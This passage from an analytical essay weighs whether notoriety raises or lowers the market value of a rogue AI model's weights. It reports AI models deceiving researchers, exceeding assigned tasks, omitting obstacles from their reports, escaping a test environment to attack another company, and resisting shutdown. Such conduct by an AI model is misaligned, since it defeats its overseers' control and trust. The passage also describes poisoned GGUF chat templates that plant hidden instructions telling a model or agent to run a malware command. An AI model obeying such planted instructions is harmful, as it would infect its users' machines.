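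The discount also depends on how people buy. Many criminal forums now offer escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. This protects buyers from a seller who delivers nothing, but not from a model that starts acting against them months later. Someone who rents access for $50 can stop paying after a disappointing month. Herley and Florêncio think the most profitable criminals avoid open markets and deal repeatedly with partners they trust. A copy sold between such partners would avoid much of the lemons discount, though the model could still act against whoever ran it.

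### Infected hacking tools and model files

Criminals have long sold each other tools that work against the buyer. Herley and Florêncio cite two studies that found hidden code in phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up fake login pages. The kits sent every password they collected to their author as well as to the criminal using them. Researchers found similar code in keyloggers, programs that record what a victim types. On one chat channel, commands for checking whether a stolen card was valid didn't work as advertised, and may have let the channel's administrator collect other people's card numbers.

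Something similar happened with uncensored models in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models from two accounts. All five were in GGUF, a common format for models that people run at home. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, which is a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. The template can add instructions the user never sees.

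An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file had a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of a computer) attached after the weights, where the software for running models ignores it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that Mir2k uploaded the files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates on the 26th. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, a Windows command tool. If the user ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. People who downloaded the files before the change got the trojan without anything to start it.

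The trojan stole saved passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, although it couldn't read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes, and could watch the screen and webcam. It mined cryptocurrency for the attacker when the computer was idle, and trying to shut the trojan down crashed Windows.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and had "cyber" and "uncensored" in their names. When a user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so nobody has reported what it did.

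People, not a rogue model, did this by tampering with the files around the weights. Düzgün released a free tool that removes the additions and leaves the weights unchanged, but no such tool exists for a model's aims. The case is still relevant to scavenged weights because they also come from strangers who may have altered the file, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus scanners raised no alert.

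The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Düzgün counts these downloads as victims in the headline but acknowledges in the article that downloads aren't people. Loading the files alone infected no computers, since a person or an agent still had to run a command, and how many were infected is unknown. Downloads rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face took the models down on 29 November, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026). So about 380 downloads came after Düzgün published the warning, although security researchers collecting samples probably made some of them.

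People downloaded the files despite the hazard. This shows that many people will run a stranger's altered model without much checking, even though Pillar Security had publicly described the template trick in July 2025. It doesn't show that they would knowingly run a dangerous model, because most of them had no specific warning about these five. The criminals on the chat channels also kept trading despite the rippers, but Herley and Florêncio think many of them were beginners with nowhere else to trade. In contrast, a criminal who is offered scavenged weights can usually choose a free model from a better-known source.

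### Liability for hosts and their customers

Hosting companies have kept selling access to WizardLM-2 because they have a permissive licence and no evidence that the model is dangerous. A rogue model's danger would be public knowledge. If the model broke into a network from a host's servers, the victim could argue that the host had known the risk and sold access anyway. Courts generally treat knowingly taking a risk more harshly than causing an unforeseeable accident, though they have barely begun to apply such rules to AI.

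Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and most hosting companies have far less money and far fewer safety staff than Anthropic. A single $1 million judgment would probably cost a host more than it ever earned from a model like WizardLM-2. The host's business customers would have similar worries, because they might be liable to their own clients and would struggle to explain why they had chosen a model known to be rogue.

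Other AI companies would probably also press hosts to drop the model. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any developer's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

However, hosts don't always act against dangerous models. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the company removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. ("Abliterated" means edited to remove refusals.) It left up other uncensored models by the same person, as well as a GLM-5.3 version whose makers claim to have tested it by generating ransomware.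 Hugging Face didn't explain the difference. If the name was the reason, a famous rogue model would be an easy target for removal, but someone could keep it online by renaming it.

### Attention from the police and from counterfeiters

Notoriety matters most to people who sell access, because they have to tell customers what they are selling. The original WormGPT was a weak model, yet it closed on the day a journalist named its maker. The police would have more reason to look for someone selling a model that had already attacked companies. Intelligence agencies might look for the seller too, particularly if a foreign government could get the same copy.

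An increase in risk could remove the profit. In the earlier example of a small model with 200 subscribers, the seller had $9,650 a month left after paying for hardware, and the risk of arrest was equivalent to a cost of $5,000 a month. If the model's reputation doubled that risk, the seller would lose $350 a month, before counting the value of their work. A criminal who keeps the model private and never names it avoids most of this added risk, unless the model itself does something that draws attention.

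A famous name also attracts fakes. Besides its two infected models, Mir2k had created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. A seller with a genuine copy of a notorious model would compete with many people falsely claiming to have one.

The authorities could deliberately add to the confusion. Herley and Florêncio discuss a proposal to flood criminal markets with worthless goods. Suppose stolen card numbers cost $1.00 to obtain, are worth $1.50 to a buyer, and sell for $1.25. If the police add one worthless number for every real one, the average number is worth only $0.75 to a buyer. That is less than the $1.00 it costs to obtain a real one, so trade stops. Herley and Florêncio think the rippers already do this without any help. Fake copies of a rogue model would disrupt sales between strangers in the same way, but not sales to a buyer who trusts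 the seller.

### What happened with commercial models

Legitimate developers treat obedience as part of what they sell. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its most advanced model. The model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

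OpenAI gave up sales of GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model, because of how it behaved, which supports the idea that disobedience lowers a model's value. The decision is weaker evidence that customers would have refused the model, since they were never offered it. OpenAI had recently reported several security incidents and may have been more worried about regulators and lawsuits than about demand.

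OpenAI's later releases suggest that customers do care whether a model misbehaves, or at least that OpenAI thinks so. In October, it promoted a cheaper model as more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the report compares GPT-6.2 with the older GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still be better than the cancelled one. But OpenAI was evidently willing to sell a model with a known fault when it judged the fault small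 enough.

OpenAI, however, didn't seem to lose revenue after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Its revenue for July to September rose nearly 50% from the previous quarter to $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the same quarter, so OpenAI didn't visibly lose ground to its main rival. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had also reported incidents in which its test models accessed outside platforms.

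The revenue figure is unaudited and comes from an anonymous source. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the growth to demand for newer models and business products, and Bloomberg adds that OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively. Revenue might have grown faster without the attack.

Growth later stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. There is little evidence that the security incidents caused either this stall or the summer's growth.

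Even perfect accounts wouldn't show what a rogue model is worth, because OpenAI's customers weren't buying the versions that broke into Hugging Face. They were renting other models, which OpenAI supervises and can correct or switch off, and they could complain to or sue a large company if something went wrong. An anonymous seller of leaked or abandoned weights offers none of this. The revenue figures suggest that customers will forgive a developer for an incident during testing, but they don't show that anyone would pay for the model that caused it.

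### Containing the model

An operator could reply that betrayal matters only if the model can do harm, and that a model can't empty a bank account it has no access to. A fraudster could run it on a computer with no internet connection, ask for emails or invoices, read them, and carry them to another machine by hand. In the earlier example, a 2% monthly chance of a $100,000 loss cost the operator $2,000 a month. If the worst a contained model could do was waste $1,000 of work, the same chance would cost $20 a month. The infected model files also fit this argument, because they harmed only people who ran the suggested command or used an agent that could run one.

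Disconnecting a rogue model from the internet works well for someone who only wants text, but a free model can often write that text just as well. A powerful model is worth most when it can work alone for hours with tools and a network connection, and a gang that wants to break into companies needs it online. Partial containment is hard even for experts, as OpenAI found when its models escaped a test environment in July. The company resumed training its most capable models in the autumn only after cutting off their internet access.

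An operator who reads the model's output can still miss a flaw in code it writes. A seller can contain the model on their own server but can't control what customers connect it to. If a customer's agent starts attacking strangers, investigators may trace the traffic back to the seller.

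## Why might a model known to be rogue gain market value?

When a developer admits that its model broke out of a test and into another company's network, criminals learn that the model can break into networks, and some might pay more for it. Other buyers might assume that the model won't refuse their requests, want to use its famous name, or hope that it can earn money for them. As with the discount, there are no recorded sales, so the evidence for a premium comes from other markets.

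### Proof of ability

Criminals have little reason to believe a seller's claims, since several chatbot sellers took payment and delivered nothing. A developer's admission is more convincing because the developer would usually rather not have made it. (AI companies do benefit from looking powerful, but a break-in is an expensive way to advertise.)

Suppose a gang would gain $200,000 if a model could carry out a particular break-in, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it can. Before other costs, the model is worth up to $60,000 to them. If news of an escape raises the gang's estimate to 60%, the model is worth up to $120,000.

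Most of that increase disappears if the gang can test the model before paying. A day on eight H100s costs about $750, and the gang could set up a practice network to attack, so news of the escape would save it little more than the cost of the test. A seller might refuse to hand over the file before being paid and offer a trial through a chat window instead, but could secretly connect that window to a commercial model. The buyer would know from the escape what the real model can do, but still not know whether the seller has it.

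An escape is also narrow evidence of a model's value to a buyer. OpenAI's models had tools and a network connection when they broke into Hugging Face, while a buyer of weights gets only a file. Skill at getting past network defences is worth a lot to a gang that extorts companies, but very little to someone who sends false invoices.

### Freedom from safeguards

A model that defied its developer may attract buyers who assume it will answer anything, though such a model can still refuse to write malware. OpenAI had reduced refusals in the models that attacked Hugging Face, so a leaked copy of that version would save an operator some work. It would probably not save much, because free tools already remove refusals from open-weight models. Notoriety adds value here mainly with customers who don't know they can get models without refusals for free.

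### A name that anyone can use

WormGPT's name has lasted much longer than the product. SOCRadar counts more than a hundred news outlets that covered the original, and judges that closing it made the brand bigger than the tool had ever been. In 2024, sellers were advertising "WormGPT 3.0" in the unverified sections of major forums, making much the same promises as the 2023 advertisements. Two ordinary websites also sold subscriptions under the name, but neither had a verifiable link to the original developer. SOCRadar thinks sites like these are either wrappers or outright scams.

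Simonovich calls WormGPT "a recognizable brand" for a class of uncensored models, and Unit 42 credits the original WormGPT with establishing the brand. The Grok and Mixtral versions that Simonovich examined didn't use the original's model. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* quotes the Mixtral version's hidden instructions, which told the model to "always create answers in WormGPT mode". A seller can put the name on any model by adding a line like that.

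It is hard to tell how much the WormGPT name is worth. WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month, within the usual range for such services, and another copycat charged $15. Those prices don't suggest that customers pay much extra for the name, though it may attract more customers.

The same thing would probably happen to a famous rogue model. In the earlier examples, a seller with 200 subscribers lost money running a trillion-parameter model but could make a profit with a small one. An imitator could make that profit by selling the small model under the rogue model's name. The person with the genuine weights couldn't easily stop this, because a criminal can't go to court over a trademark.

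WormGPT was also famous for doing what criminals asked. A model famous for ignoring its operators might attract as much attention, but fewer operators would want to depend on it.

### Truth Terminal

In 2024, an eccentric chatbot called Truth Terminal became associated with a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth more than a billion dollars. Its creator was Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to Helm in The Information. He made it by fine-tuning Meta's open-weight Llama 70B on his conversations with a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus that he had talked out of its usual restraint. The bot posted jokes, obscenities and religious ideas on X. It had never escaped from anyone's control, but many people liked it because they believed it was acting on its own.

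Truth Terminal was much less independent than it looked. Lazar (2024) explains in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* that Ayrey filtered out racist posts, chose which messages the bot would answer, and carried out its financial decisions himself. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey describes choosing among possible continuations of the model's text. He has also said that the bot wrote all its own posts, which can still be true because the model produced the words he chose from.

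The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the bot $50,000 in bitcoin that summer. In October, someone launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a memecoin (a cryptocurrency based on a joke) named after one of the bot's favourite subjects. Lazar says an unknown person created the coin, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, also credit an anonymous developer. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, write that Truth Terminal issued the coin itself, but this appears to be wrong.

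GOAT peaked at $1.36 on 17 November 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus*. Almost a billion coins existed, so their total market value was about $1.36 billion. This figure is the latest trade price multiplied by the number of coins, and the holders couldn't all have sold at that price.

The bot and its creator owned very little of this. In October, the bot's wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT and Ayrey had 1.25 million, together about 0.3% of the supply. The wallet's value passed a million dollars when the price reached $0.52. Lazar thought the bot could probably have sold its coins for a good part of their value. Ayrey said at the time that he hadn't traded any GOAT. Early buyers who sold near the top probably made the most, and their gains came from the people who bought their coins.

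The best evidence of what buyers were paying for came on 20 October, when the bot misspelled "groups" and some followers concluded that a human was writing the posts. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that the price then fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. Memecoin prices often swing sharply, so the typo may not explain the whole fall. But the fall suggests that buyers were partly attracted by the bot's apparent independence, and a model that really had escaped its developer would have an even more appealing story.

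By August 2026, GOAT had fallen 99% from its peak and its total value was about $14 million, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. If the bot's wallet still held 1.93 million coins, they were worth about $27,000.

People who bought GOAT got a coin, not the model, and neither they nor the person who launched the coin needed the model's weights. Someone could launch a coin named after a rogue model today even if nobody was running the model. Fame brought money to the bot's own wallet mainly through gifts. The blogger amistrongeryet wrote in October 2024 that people kept sending it new memecoins, hoping it would promote them. An investor with a stake in GOAT told Unchained that the bot could replace paid promoters. An operator who revived a famous model might receive similar gifts, but would first need an account that people followed and a way to convince them that the model was genuine.

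### Agents that pay their own bills

Other projects turned the idea of an independent AI into a product. Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched on 25 December 2024, ran AI agents that were supposed to pay for their own computing. Each agent launched a memecoin, promoted it on X and paid for its hardware from the proceeds. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring. If the coin didn't reach that value by a deadline, for example within 14 days, the agent was supposed to delete itself.

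Hu and Rong studied the project using the agents' posts, blockchain records and two interviews with the developers. The original agent produced 13 descendants over four further generations, and by May 2025 all of them were gone. The original survived with $114,072 in its wallet. At the median price used earlier, that would be enough to rent eight H100s for about five months.

The agents posted, launched coins and created offspring by themselves. But they all used the same language model, and a parent passed on settings and instructions, with some random changes. This was very different from a model stealing its own weights. The agents also needed a lot of human help. The developers had to redesign the launch process twice because automated traders bought up new coins the moment they appeared, leaving little for anyone else. The developers could also shut down any agent, and X could suspend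 the accounts the agents relied on for publicity.

The income came from people speculating on the coins, so Spore.fun doesn't show that an agent can support itself by selling useful work. The timing also helped. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that money poured into the first two offspring's coins almost immediately. Later agents did worse, partly because enthusiasm for memecoins had faded.

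The description of the open-source project *Automaton* promises an AI that pays its own way, copies itself and improves over time with no human involved. COAI Research's *Position* attributes the project to Conway Research and quotes its rule that an agent that cannot pay stops existing. *Position* also warns that such agents could gradually take power away from people. Neither the project's description nor this warning is evidence that an agent has covered its costs.

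### A rogue model as a source of income

If a rogue model could earn money, someone might keep it running without trusting it. Suppose an operator rents eight H100s for $750 a day and charges a model $1,000 a day, in advance, to use them. The operator makes about $7,500 a month. If a payment doesn't arrive, the operator switches the server off and loses almost nothing. Landlords and hosting companies routinely deal with strangers this way.

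Charging a model rent might even work better if the model wants to keep running, since it would have a reason to pay. Experiments in which models resisted shutdown make this motive conceivable, but nobody has shown a model paying rent because of it.

An operator who has a choice would still prefer a model that hands over everything it earns. Suppose an obedient model earns $40,000 a month and a rogue model on the same hardware hands over only three-quarters of its earnings. The rogue model has to earn about $53,300 a month to bring the operator the same income. If running it also adds $5,000 a month to the operator's expected cost of punishment, it has to earn $60,000, 50% more than the obedient model.

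The operator also needs access to the money, which depends on who controls the wallet. Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallet, so the bot couldn't spend anything without him. Spore.fun's agents kept their wallet keys in a sealed part of the processor that even the hardware's owner can't read. An operator who used that design would depend on the model to pay them. Hu and Rong point out that agents can also buy computing power with cryptocurrency on open marketplaces and move to whichever machine is cheapest. A model that could move its own weights this way would no longer need its first operator, and competition between hosts would push what they could charge down towards the cost of the hardware.

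A model could also deceive its operator about where the money came from. Regular payments that look like income from programming jobs might come from fraud, and the operator would have little reason to ask. Strangers might also influence an agent that handles money by repeating something until it enters the agent's memory. On Spore.fun, people did this with an insult, and the agent began using it.

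If victims or the police traced a crime to the server, the police could arrest the operator. Someone who had deliberately loaded a famous rogue model couldn't plausibly claim not to know what was running, as a hosting company might. If an arrest cost the operator $500,000, as in the earlier example, a 1% monthly chance of arrest would reduce the expected monthly profit from $7,500 to $2,500, and a 1.5% chance would eliminate it.

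Ordinary models also compete for the same work. *Coinbase Says Let the AI Agents Trade Fartcoin* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts to trade within limits the customers set. Permission to trade doesn't make an agent profitable, but someone who wants to try can lawfully use an obedient model and keep any profit.

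### Which buyers would pay more

The table shows how notoriety might change what different buyers would pay for the weights. All of its entries are inferences, because nobody has observed these prices.

| Buyer | What notoriety adds | What it takes away | Likely effect on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful firm | Very little, since tests already show ability | Legal safety and customers' trust | Falls, often to nothing |
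| Seller of access | A name that attracts customers | Safety from the police | Little change or a fall, because imitators can use the name too |
| Fraud group | Little, unless the work involves hacking | Confidence that the model will obey | Falls |
| Extortion group | Evidence that the model can break into networks | Confidence that the model will obey, and safety from the police | Could rise if the group thinks it can control the model |
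| Speculator or enthusiast | Novelty and a good story | Little, while interest lasts | May rise briefly, though much of the money would go to coins and imitations |

A thief with the only copy needs just one buyer, so it doesn't matter much that most people would refuse the model. But the thief might not get a high price. If one extortion group would pay up to $100,000 and the next-highest bidder would pay $10,000, the group needs to offer only slightly more than $10,000 to win an auction. Notoriety could therefore make a model much more valuable to one group without making the thief much richer.
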